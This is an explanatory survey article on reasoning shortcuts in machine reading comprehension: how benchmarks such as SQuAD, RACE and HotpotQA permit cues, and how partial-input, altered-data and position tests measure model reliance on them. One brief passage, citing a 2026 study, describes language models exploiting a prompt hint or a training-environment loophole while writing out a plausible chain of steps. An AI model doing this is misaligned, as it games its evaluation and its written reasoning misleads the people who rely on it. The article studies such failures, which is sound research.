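# Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension: How They Arise, How They Are Measured and How They Are Reduced

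## What is a reasoning shortcut in reading comprehension?

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given passage or set of passages. Researchers in natural language processing treat it as a test of understanding because a program that can answer questions about an unfamiliar text appears to have understood some of it. In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) postulate that any human or machine that can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it. They consider this ability sufficient for understanding but not necessary, and they prefer questions to the formal notations of linguistics because none of those notations captures the full meaning of a paragraph.

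A reasoning shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer without the reading that the question's writer intended. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions written by particular people under particular instructions, and those questions often contain such cues. A model that has learned to follow a cue will score well on the benchmark but may fail once the cue is removed.

### The task and its benchmarks

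An example in a reading-comprehension benchmark has a passage, a question and at least one reference answer. Benchmarks differ mainly in the form of the answer. In span extraction, the model marks a stretch of words in the passage. In multiple choice, it picks from a short list of options. In fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions, it supplies a word or name that has been deleted from a text. In free-answer benchmarks, it writes its own answer. Multi-hop questions can take any of these forms, and are intended to make the reader combine facts from two or more passages.

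The format matters because it determines how many answers a model has to choose among. Gardner and colleagues argue that shortcuts almost always arise from a limited set of possible answers. They point out that span extraction is in effect multiple choice with about a hundred options, and far fewer once a model has learned what a likely answer looks like.

Much of the research uses four benchmarks. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which set the pattern for span extraction. The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers could see the paragraph as they wrote, but the interface reminded them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting.

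*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, and models are scored by accuracy. In one passage, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she cannot pay the postage. One option gives this as her reason, but it is wrong because she had already read the message in signs on the envelope. Such an option is a distractor, meaning text that resembles what the question asks for but does not answer it.

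DROP contains 96,567 questions that require operations such as addition, counting or sorting on information in a Wikipedia paragraph. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. To build the dataset, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran an existing neural model, BiDAF, in the background while crowdworkers wrote questions, and accepted only those that BiDAF got wrong.

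HotpotQA is the standard multi-hop benchmark, with 112,779 questions. In its main setting, the model receives ten Wikipedia paragraphs: two that a crowdworker used to write the question and eight distractors retrieved by keyword search. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes bridge questions, where the reader must first identify an intermediate entity, from comparison questions about two entities of the same kind. For example, a bridge question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter requires the reader to work out that this is Thom Yorke. The crowdworkers also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to answer the question.

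### Exact match and F1

Two people who agree on an answer may still mark slightly different spans, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored SQuAD in two ways. Exact match gives a prediction 1 if it equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For F1, the scorer treats prediction and reference as unordered bags of words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

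F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "John Elway" and the model predicts "quarterback John Elway". Two of the three predicted words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then (4/3) / (5/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best match. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually given as a percentage.

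Differences in phrasing lower exact match more than F1, even for human answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', people reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Ordinary F1 can also be too lenient with numbers. It would give "12 yards" a score of 0.5 against "13 yards" because they share half their words, so Dua and colleagues set F1 to zero in DROP whenever the numbers disagree. None of these scores measures how a model found its answer.

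### Intended reasoning and shortcut

By the early 2020s, pre-trained models in the style of BERT, the text encoder Google released in 2018, had passed the human score on the SQuAD leaderboard, yet small changes to the text still made them fail. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner et al., 2022) reviews the research that tried to explain this. It defines a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model perform well on a task without acquiring all the knowledge the task was meant to teach. The shortcut is called a reasoning shortcut if the task was supposed to involve a step of reasoning. Its opposite is the intended reasoning, which is the steps the question's writers meant a reader to take from the text to the answer.

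On their account, the damage from shortcuts appears mostly outside the original benchmark, on adversarial examples and out-of-distribution tests. Adversarial examples are ones that someone has altered to mislead a model but that a human can still answer. Out-of-distribution tests use data from a different source than the training data.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example from SQuAD. The passage comes from the Wikipedia article on the film *Spectre*. According to its first sentence, hackers attacked Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released details of confidential e-mails between executives. The following sentences are about memos on the film's production and a statement by Eon Productions. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?"

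| Intended reasoning | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Find the event in the passage that matches the question | Read "when" and look for a date |
| Recognise that releasing confidential e-mails implies getting into the e-mail system | Find "November 2014", the only date in the passage |
| Give the date of that event | Give that date |

Both columns end in the answer "November 2014", which earns full marks. The opening sentence also provides a second cue because it shares the words "hackers", "Sony" and "Pictures" with the question. A model could therefore pick the right sentence by matching words, even if another date appeared further down.

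The definition depends on what the makers of a question intended, so the boundary of what counts as a shortcut is unclear. Matching words is part of ordinary reading, and some questions require little else. Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers label a sample of RACE questions by the reasoning they need, and 15.8% needed only word matching, compared with 39.8% for SQuAD in an earlier study they cite. A model that answers such a question by matching words has not obviously skipped any required reasoning, but its score is then little evidence of whether it can do more. Gardner and colleagues trace this problem to the way SQuAD was made, since its incentives encouraged workers to paraphrase part of the paragraph and replace a noun phrase with a question word.

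### Permitting, learning and using a shortcut

Research on shortcuts makes three different claims, and they need different evidence:

- A dataset permits a shortcut: the cue is there, and following it gives correct answers.
- A model can learn the shortcut from the data.
- A given model uses the shortcut when it has the complete example in front of it.

In the *Spectre* case, anyone can verify that the dataset permits a shortcut by counting the dates. Sugawara and colleagues also gave BiDAF only the word "When" from the question, and it returned "November 2014", so a trained model can exploit the cue. BiDAF gave the same answer to the full question, but that answer is compatible with either column of the table. To find out which route the model took, one would have to make a change, such as adding a second date to the passage, and see whether the answer changed.

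Researchers often move too quickly from showing that a model can use a shortcut to concluding that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this step on a neighbouring task, natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. On the SNLI benchmark, a partial-input model that saw only the hypothesis reached 70%, while a model that saw both sentences reached 91%. Srikanth and Rudinger then took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed but the hypothesis did not. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. The full-input model, RoBERTa, scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change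 in SNLI. It scored only 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment, so the cues still had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but does not prove that it is.

That result came from one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. There seems to be no general answer, so each pairing of model and dataset needs its own test.

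In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) measure separately how far a multi-hop dataset permits answers without connecting the facts and how far a given model gets its score that way. To test the dataset, they train the strongest available type of model on versions of each question that never show all the supporting facts together. To test a given model, they leave it unchanged and count only what it scores on both the original question and the reduced versions.

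Ho and colleagues report that, on one task of a synthetic benchmark, a model given only the question came within two percentage points of the best model that also received the passage. They infer that models are not solving the task as expected. However, the result shows only that the task permits a shortcut and that a model can learn it, not what the best model did with the passage.

The same confusion can arise with current large language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from inference examples and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy various systems, including eight large language models, kept. The models that answered directly kept 36–72% on the benchmark MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators had written hypotheses to fool strong models. The MNLI figures might have reflected a property of the models,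 such as having memorised the benchmark, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new examples that no model could have seen. All eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style than on items written without its cues. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38% against 43%), though it was tested on only 400 examples per task.

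Studies of large language models have also broadened the term. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" to mean exploiting a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the training environment while still writing out a plausible chain of steps. A correct answer counts as a hint-based shortcut if it becomes wrong when the hint is removed. This directly tests whether a model used the cue, but it works only for a cue that someone has identified and can remove. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, adds factual shortcuts, where a model links question and answer directly without forming the intermediate step.

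Models sometimes succeed on partial input without relying on a shallow cue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave 12 large language models the answer options without the question, and the models' written reasoning showed both simple shortcuts and less problematic strategies.

### How Ho and colleagues organise the field

Ho and colleagues find four types of shortcut in the literature. The first is entity type, the cue in the *Spectre* example, where the question word narrows the answer to one candidate. The second is text overlap, meaning shared wording between question and passage or between training and test examples. The third, statistical bias, is a looser category for other regularities, such as patterns in the answer options that reveal the correct one. The fourth is position bias, where the answer tends to appear in a predictable place, such as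 the first sentence.

They sort the tests for shortcuts into four families:

| Family | Group | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data | External | Changes the passage, question or options and checks the new answer |
| Partial input | External | Trains or tests a model with part of the example missing |
| Reasoning steps | Internal | Asks for the steps between question and answer, often as sub-questions |
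| Language skills | Internal | Tests abilities that the question presupposes, such as handling negation |

All four families of tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Even the internal tests don't look inside the network, but they include questions about the reasoning as well as the final answer. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that internal tests explain more and come closer to how people answer questions. However, a model that fails a question about negation evidently lacks some skill, but the failure does not identify the cue it relied on instead. Partial-input tests mainly show which shortcuts a dataset permits, while tests with altered data come closest to showing which ones a particular model uses.

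The survey has limits, most of which Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They revised it in 2023, but it covers pre-trained models of BERT's generation and leaves large language models to later work. It has no section on why models learn shortcuts. Ho and colleagues selected prominent studies and don't claim to cover them all, and they expect that more types of shortcut remain undiscovered. Much of the evidence on remedies comes from a single dataset, Adversarial SQuAD, a version of SQuAD with distracting sentences added to the passages. It is a challenge set, a test built to expose one particular weakness, and Ho and colleagues found few public challenge sets for other reading-comprehension benchmarks.

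## Which shortcuts do reading-comprehension benchmarks allow?

Ho and colleagues distinguish four types of shortcut, based on answer type, shared wording, position and answer options. They differ in how often they occur in benchmarks and how much they help a model. Shortcuts based on answer type and shared wording are common across many datasets, while the main evidence on position and answer options comes from two, SQuAD and RACE.

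### Answer type

In the *Spectre* example, BiDAF could find the answer using only the word "when" from the question. Sugawara and colleagues estimated how much such cues help in general by giving a model the full passage but only the first k words of each question. They kept the first k words instead of picking out question words because some datasets rarely use question words, such as MS MARCO, whose questions are search-engine queries. They tested 12 datasets, using the Gated-Attention Reader, a neural model from the same period as BiDAF, for multiple choice and BiDAF for the rest.

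| Dataset | Score | Full question | 4 words | 2 words | 1 word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | F1 | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | F1 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| QAngaroo | F1 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| RACE | Accuracy (chance 25) | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCScript | Accuracy (chance 50) | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| MCTest | Accuracy (chance 25) | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |

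The average SQuAD question has about 12 words, but the first four, such as "When did hackers get", were enough for more than half of the full score. Scores varied widely between questions. Given only the first two words, BiDAF reached an F1 of at least 50 on 22.4% of questions and scored little on the rest.

QAngaroo is the extreme case. Its questions are knowledge-base entries with one part left blank, and filling the blank is meant to require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. One question consists of the relation "country_of_citizenship" and the name Henry VI of England. Without the name, a reader can't tell whose citizenship to look for. Yet BiDAF's F1 score fell by only 1.8 points when it was given the relation alone, so nearly all the questions it could answer must have been answerable from the type of fact requested.

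On RACE, the model kept about two-thirds of its margin over chance when it saw only one word of the question, although answer type should help less in multiple choice, where all the options are usually of the right type. Sugawara and colleagues infer that in these cases the wrong options occur less often in the passage than the right one, or not at all. A small drop does not always indicate a strong cue. On MCTest, the model did slightly better with one word than with the full question, but it was never far above chance, so it probably could not make much use of the full questions.

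### Shared wording between question and passage

Ho and colleagues illustrate text overlap with a SQuAD passage on geology. The passage states that finding the key bed may help determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. The question begins "Finding what helps to determine" and then repeats the rest of the sentence almost word for word. A reader who doesn't know what a key bed is can still find the answer by matching the two sentences.

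Sugawara and colleagues measured how often the correct answer appears in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. Before counting shared words, they removed very frequent ones such as "the" and reduced the rest to their stems. On SQuAD, where a passage has about five sentences, that sentence contained the correct answer for 76.3% of the questions. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the others.

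The 14-point gap suggests that overlap helps, but it also limits how much BiDAF could have relied on overlap. A model that always answered from the sentence most similar to the question would score close to zero on the remaining 23.7% of questions. BiDAF must have had another way to find those answers, either by reading or by using a different cue.

The cue is less common in other datasets. In NewsQA, whose articles run to about 30 sentences, the most similar sentence contained the answer to 46.3% of questions, and BiDAF scored 6 points higher on those questions than on the rest. In TriviaQA the share was 20.5%, but the difference was 20 points. In RACE, accuracy was lower where the most similar sentence contained the answer (40.8%) than where it did not (43.3%).

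Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to passages, gives the clearest sign that sentences without the answer can mislead a model. Sugawara and colleagues tested BiDAF on questions whose answer was in the passage sentence most similar to the question. It scored 58.2 with the whole passage and 81.1 with only that sentence. On ordinary SQuAD, deleting the other sentences raised the score by only two points.

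### Questions that resist both cues

To measure performance without the two cues, Sugawara and colleagues defined a hard subset of each dataset. A question counts as hard if the model scores zero when the question is cut to its first two words and the correct answer is not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. On SQuAD, 15.7% of questions were hard, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2, compared with 77.2 overall. On RACE, 58.8% were hard, and accuracy on them was 23.5%, compared with 42.7% overall.

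These figures don't show that a shortcut can solve all of the other 84.3% of SQuAD, because a question leaves the hard subset if the model's answer from two words of the question shares even one word with the reference. The low scores on the hard subset are also partly due to how it was selected, because it consists of questions that the same model had already got wrong with two words. This effect can be strong, as on MCTest, where accuracy on the hard subset was 4.3%. Random guessing would give 25%, so a lack of reading ability can't explain the score.

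Sugawara and colleagues got better evidence by labelling 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each of the 12 datasets by hand, without knowing which group a question came from. Among the valid SQuAD questions, 59.1% of the easy ones and 21.7% of the hard ones needed only word matching, while 22.7% of the easy ones and 47.8% of the hard ones needed outside knowledge. In 10 of the 12 datasets, word matching was more common among easy questions and knowledge was more common among hard ones.

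The same check suggests that answer type alone is often not enough to identify the answer. Only 23.3% of the easy SQuAD questions, and 10% of the hard ones, had a single plausible candidate in the passage, so the *Spectre* question, with its one date, is not typical. When BiDAF succeeded with a few words, it may often have chosen among several candidates by the wording that usually surrounds a correct answer. Sugawara and colleagues had allowed for this possibility when they designed the test.

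They advise against simply throwing out the easy questions, because filtering can introduce new biases. They recommend keeping the two cues in mind while collecting questions.

### Overlap between training and test questions

A test question can also share its wording with a training question, in which case a model may not need a passage because it can repeat the answer it has learned. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for such repetition in three open-domain datasets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. These datasets supply questions without passages, so a model must find a relevant text itself or answer from memory. None contains exact duplicates, and their makers had divided the questions at random between training and test.

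Lewis and colleagues used an automatic search to find that 58–72% of test answers are also answers in the training data. Repeated questions are harder to detect because their wording may differ, so annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset by hand. For each one, they read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any paraphrases. They found a paraphrase for 28–34% of the test questions. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by a word or two, as with "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

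Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on each kind of question. The table gives exact match on Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads 100 retrieved documents) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (no documents) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (no documents) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
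| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour system returns the answer to the most similar training question, so it can never produce a new answer. It still did as well as BART, a neural model that is in principle far more flexible. About a third of the test questions repeat training questions, and these repeats account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points. They account for about 23 of the 51.4 points scored by Fusion-in-Decoder, the best system of the time, which depended much less on repetition because it had access to documents.

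Memorisation does not explain the whole difference between the columns. As Lewis and colleagues point out, common answers such as countries and famous people are likely to recur in the training data, so the answers in the last column are rarer and probably harder. The proportions also do not apply directly to benchmarks such as SQuAD, where each question comes with its own paragraph.

### Answer position

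In SQuAD, answers are often near the start of the passage. Of the 87,599 training questions, 28,263 (32%) have their answer in the first sentence, more than in any other sentence. Span-extraction models may be particularly prone to learning this pattern because they are trained to predict the positions where the answer starts and ends.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested how far a model would rely on the answer's position if nothing in training contradicted that cue. They trained BERT only on the 28,263 questions with first-sentence answers and tested it on the ordinary development set, where its F1 was 37.5. BERT trained on a random sample of the same size reached 85.1, so the small amount of data did not cause the low score. The drop came almost entirely from questions with answers outside the first sentence. The biased model scored 85.8 when the answer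 was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else.

In two further experiments, Ko and colleagues kept the same training questions about first sentences but changed the passages. Shuffling the sentences in each passage brought F1 back up to 81.9, and cutting each passage down to its first sentence brought it back to 81.2. The questions were therefore not too easy to learn from once the answer no longer stood at the front of a longer text. Other architectures had the same weakness. BiDAF fell from 70.5 to 27.9, and XLNet, which encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute position, fell from 88.3 to 45.3.

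Ko and colleagues showed that BERT can learn to favour first-sentence answers when it is trained on an artificially skewed selection of examples. When they trained it on all of SQuAD, it showed no measurable preference, with an F1 of 88.7 for first-sentence answers and 88.6 for the rest. The full training set is also skewed towards the first sentence, but two-thirds of its answers are elsewhere. Ho and colleagues cite this work less precisely, as showing position bias in SQuAD.

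The danger is therefore greatest when a dataset is heavily skewed, or when a model is applied to texts whose answers are in different places. Ko and colleagues found similar drops after skewing NewsQA and Natural Questions, although those skewed training sets were also smaller than the originals. They suggested that models that write out an answer, as current language models do, would be less affected than models that predict positions, but they did not test this.

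### Regularities in answer options

People also write the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, and these may differ from the right ones in ways that have nothing to do with the passage. For example, if "all of the above" is usually correct when it appears, a model can learn to choose it without using the passage.

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, searched for such preferences in models trained on RACE. They collected 8,372 options and had BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT score each one as a possible answer to 346 questions about other passages. For every stray option they computed an interference score, the share of questions for which the model rated it above all four real options:

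interference score = (questions where the stray option outscores all four real options) / (all questions tested)

A model that judged options by the passage should score them near zero, but most options scored above zero, and a few reached about 0.8. Lin and colleagues call options that are often chosen in this way magnet options. The strongest were combinations such as "all the above", but ordinary sentences could also be magnets. "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" scored about 0.34 on average.

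They then replaced one wrong option in each RACE question with a magnet option, without changing the passage, the question or the right answer. In one example, they added the option "misfortune may be an actual blessing" to a question on quantum computing. When the replacement was "A, B and C", RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 29.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and ALBERT-large's fell from 75.2% to 6.4%. Twenty people who answered a small sample of questions did no worse on the altered ones, scoring 94% on them and 90% on the originals.

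The result for "A, B and C" overstates how badly the models read. The models scored each option separately, with only the passage and question, so they never saw what A, B and C stood for. Unlike the human readers, they could not check such an option and could only rely on what they had learned in training about options of that kind. The sentence about the end of the movie allows a fairer comparison, because a model could use the passage and question to reject it. This option lowered RoBERTa-large's score by 4.8 points, from 84.6% to 79.8%, but lowered the weaker BERT-base's score by 23 points, from 61.4% to 38.1%.

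Lin and colleagues also have evidence that the preferences come from RACE. The options a model favoured before it was trained on RACE differed from those it favoured afterwards. After training, different models tended to favour the same options, with an average correlation of about 0.76, as one would expect if they had all learned the same regularities from the data.

Current language models can also prefer an option because of its place in the list. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge without passages. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and took the difference between the best and worst accuracy. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was 15.3 points when it answered directly and 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples,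 so the prompt can make the bias worse. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 3.6 and 2.2 points.

Asking Qwen3-1.7B to reason step by step before answering reduced its difference to about 5 points. This was less reliable outside English, and GPT-5.2 still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese. A preference for one letter doesn't raise a model's score on the standard version of MMLU, because the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. It would become a shortcut only on a test where one letter was correct more often than the others.

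### Shared wording in long documents

The needle-in-a-haystack test, a popular test of how well language models handle very long documents, contains a strong overlap cue. The tester hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks a question about it. The question often repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by literal matching, much as in the geology example from SQuAD.

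*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the question and the needle share almost no wording. One needle places a character's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden, so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In texts of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Llama 3.3 70B answered 98.5% of questions correctly when the questions repeated the needle's wording. Without shared wording, it answered 56.2% correctly when the connection took one step of knowledge and 25.9% when it took two.

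Removing the shared words also adds a step of inference, so the drop does not measure the effect of overlap alone. However, Modarressi and colleagues found that models did well on the same kind of question in short texts. Evidently, the models can make the inference but have trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long text when it shares no words with the question.

Small models still have this problem in late 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% to 17.2% as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its score on a more ordinary question-answering task fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. A test that permits word matching would therefore make the model look much better at handling long texts.

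The strongest models mostly pass the simpler form of the test. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters. One of their needles mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-step question asks who cannot eat a fish-based meal. The two-step question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model must also know that brandade contains fish. GPT-5 answered every one-step question correctly at all lengths up to at least 700,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered them all correctly at 200,000 characters, but its accuracy fell to 56% at 700,000.

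Sonnet 4.5 did far better on another test in the same study, in which the surrounding sentences shared little wording with the relevant facts. It scored between 93% and 100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters, even though each question required two separate facts. Banerjee and colleagues attribute these scores to how easily the facts stood out from the rest of the text. Length alone therefore does not explain the failures on the NoLiMa questions.

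Requiring a second step of knowledge hurt some models more than others. At 100,000 characters, GPT-5 still answered every two-step question correctly, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 dropped from 88% on one-step questions to 50% on two-step questions. Banerjee and colleagues tried only 16 combinations of needle and location at each length, so a single answer changes a score by about six points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a drop from 100% to 56% means seven more wrong answers out of 16.

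### Position in long documents

Language models also use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near the beginning or end. This "lost in the middle" effect was once large. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 scored more than 20 points lower when the relevant document was in the middle.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document through five positions and compared the best and worst exact-match scores. In English, the difference was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at either end. Some of the larger models varied more in Arabic, where the difference for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points. Versions of DeepSeek that reason at length before answering varied less across positions than the same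 models without that reasoning.

These small differences may somewhat understate the effect of position. Li and colleagues drew the 19 irrelevant documents at random from the same dataset, and random documents are easier to dismiss than ones a search engine returned for the question. But position does not necessarily matter more in realistic search results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position had only a marginal effect in practical retrieval systems, where an unfavourable position reduces the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones.

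The effect differs from the one Ko and colleagues produced in BERT. Their model had learned to choose answers from the positions where they usually appear, which raises its score on any test with the same skew. A language model that misses information in the middle of a document has a weakness in reading long inputs, whether or not any benchmark rewards it. This weakness resembles the BERT shortcut only if a test places most of its answers near the beginning or end, because the model can then score well despite missing information elsewhere.

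## How much can a model answer with part of the input missing?

Many shortcuts use only part of an example. A model that looks for the only date in a passage needs just one word of the question, and a model that always picks "all of the above" needs neither the question nor the passage. Researchers can therefore look for shortcuts by deleting or scrambling part of every example and counting how many questions a model still answers correctly. Ho and colleagues call such partial-input models artifact-based.

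### Running the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input the model will see, such as the question alone or, in a multi-hop dataset, a single paragraph.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

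A partial-input score means little without the score expected by chance and the score the same kind of model reaches with complete examples. If the partial-input score is well above chance, the visible part contains a usable cue. If it is also close to the score with complete examples, the missing part added little for that kind of model.

The third step is easy to skip, because it takes less work to feed reduced examples to a model already trained on complete ones. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* explains that if such a model keeps its answer, it may have been ignoring the missing part all along, or it may just be reacting oddly to a kind of input it has never seen.

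### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the test on five benchmarks and found large differences between them. They replaced the hidden part with useless text instead of leaving it blank, to keep each model's architecture unchanged. For passage-only models, they kept each passage with its answer but attached a random question. For question-only models, they randomised the passage, and where the answer had to come from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

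| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-Attention Reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-Attention Reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Gated-Attention Reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
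| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word deleted. The model picks the missing word from ten candidates. The passage was of little use for prepositions, which a reader can often guess from the rest of the sentence. On verbs and prepositions, a memory network given only the question beat one given the passage as well, which suggests that the passage interfered with its predictions more than it helped. The memory network was weak, scoring only 35.0% on names when given both the passage and the question.

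In CNN and Who-did-What, the model must fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story. Who-did-What has 3.5 candidates per question on average, so guessing would give roughly 30%, and the passage-only model reached 52.2%. CNN's makers replaced all names with anonymous markers, which stopped models from using what they had learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton consider CNN the best designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they studied. The passage-only model still reached 38.3% on it, while picking at random from the 26 entities in an average passage would give about 4%.

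The bAbI benchmark has 20 tasks, with texts and questions generated from templates and a vocabulary of 150 words. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks. On task 18, a question-only model reached 91%, against 93% for the full model. However, Kaushik and Lipton give no chance levels for these tasks, and random guessing would score about 50% on a task with two possible answers.

Kaushik and Lipton found the opposite on SQuAD, which they called unusually carefully designed. The low scores show that QANet needed both the question and the passage, but not how much reasoning it had to do with them. Questions and passages in SQuAD share a lot of wording, which suggests that it often had to do little.

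### Scrambling and stripping the text

Shuffling the words of a passage is a less crude change than deleting it, because shuffling keeps the vocabulary but makes the text unreadable. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried both in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, training BERT on the altered data. The table gives its accuracy on four test sets. RACE-M and RACE-H are the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE, MCScript has stories about everyday activities, and DREAM has dialogues from English examinations.

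| Training data | RACE-M | RACE-H | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 62.8 |
| Passage words shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Passage removed | 48.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 | 41.9 |
| Question removed | 57.7 | 57.8 | 84.5 | 62.2 |
| Both removed | 41.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 | 41.5 |
| No training, longest option | 29.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 | 34.3 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

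BERT did much better than chance even when trained on the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gains only a few points, so length explains little of BERT's advantage over chance.

The shuffling results are harder to interpret because Si and colleagues altered only the training data. The test passages were normal, and BERT had already learned about word order during pre-training. The scores show that BERT can learn to choose answers from unreadable training passages, but not that it could answer the test questions from unreadable text. The conclusion that BERT doesn't need correct syntax for the task is therefore too strong.

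Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, instead trained BERT on intact data and shortened or removed only the test questions. On Natural Questions, F1 fell from 73.5 to 50.3 when the model was given only the first word of each question, and to 32.7 when it was given no question. Some of that last score requires no training, since a program that always returned the first person named in the passage scored 24.1.

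On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, BERT's F1 was 75.6 with the full question, 22.8 with only one word of it and 49.5 with no question. The score was higher with no question than with one word because about half of the test questions have no answer, and a model given an empty question tends to predict "no answer", which is correct for that half.

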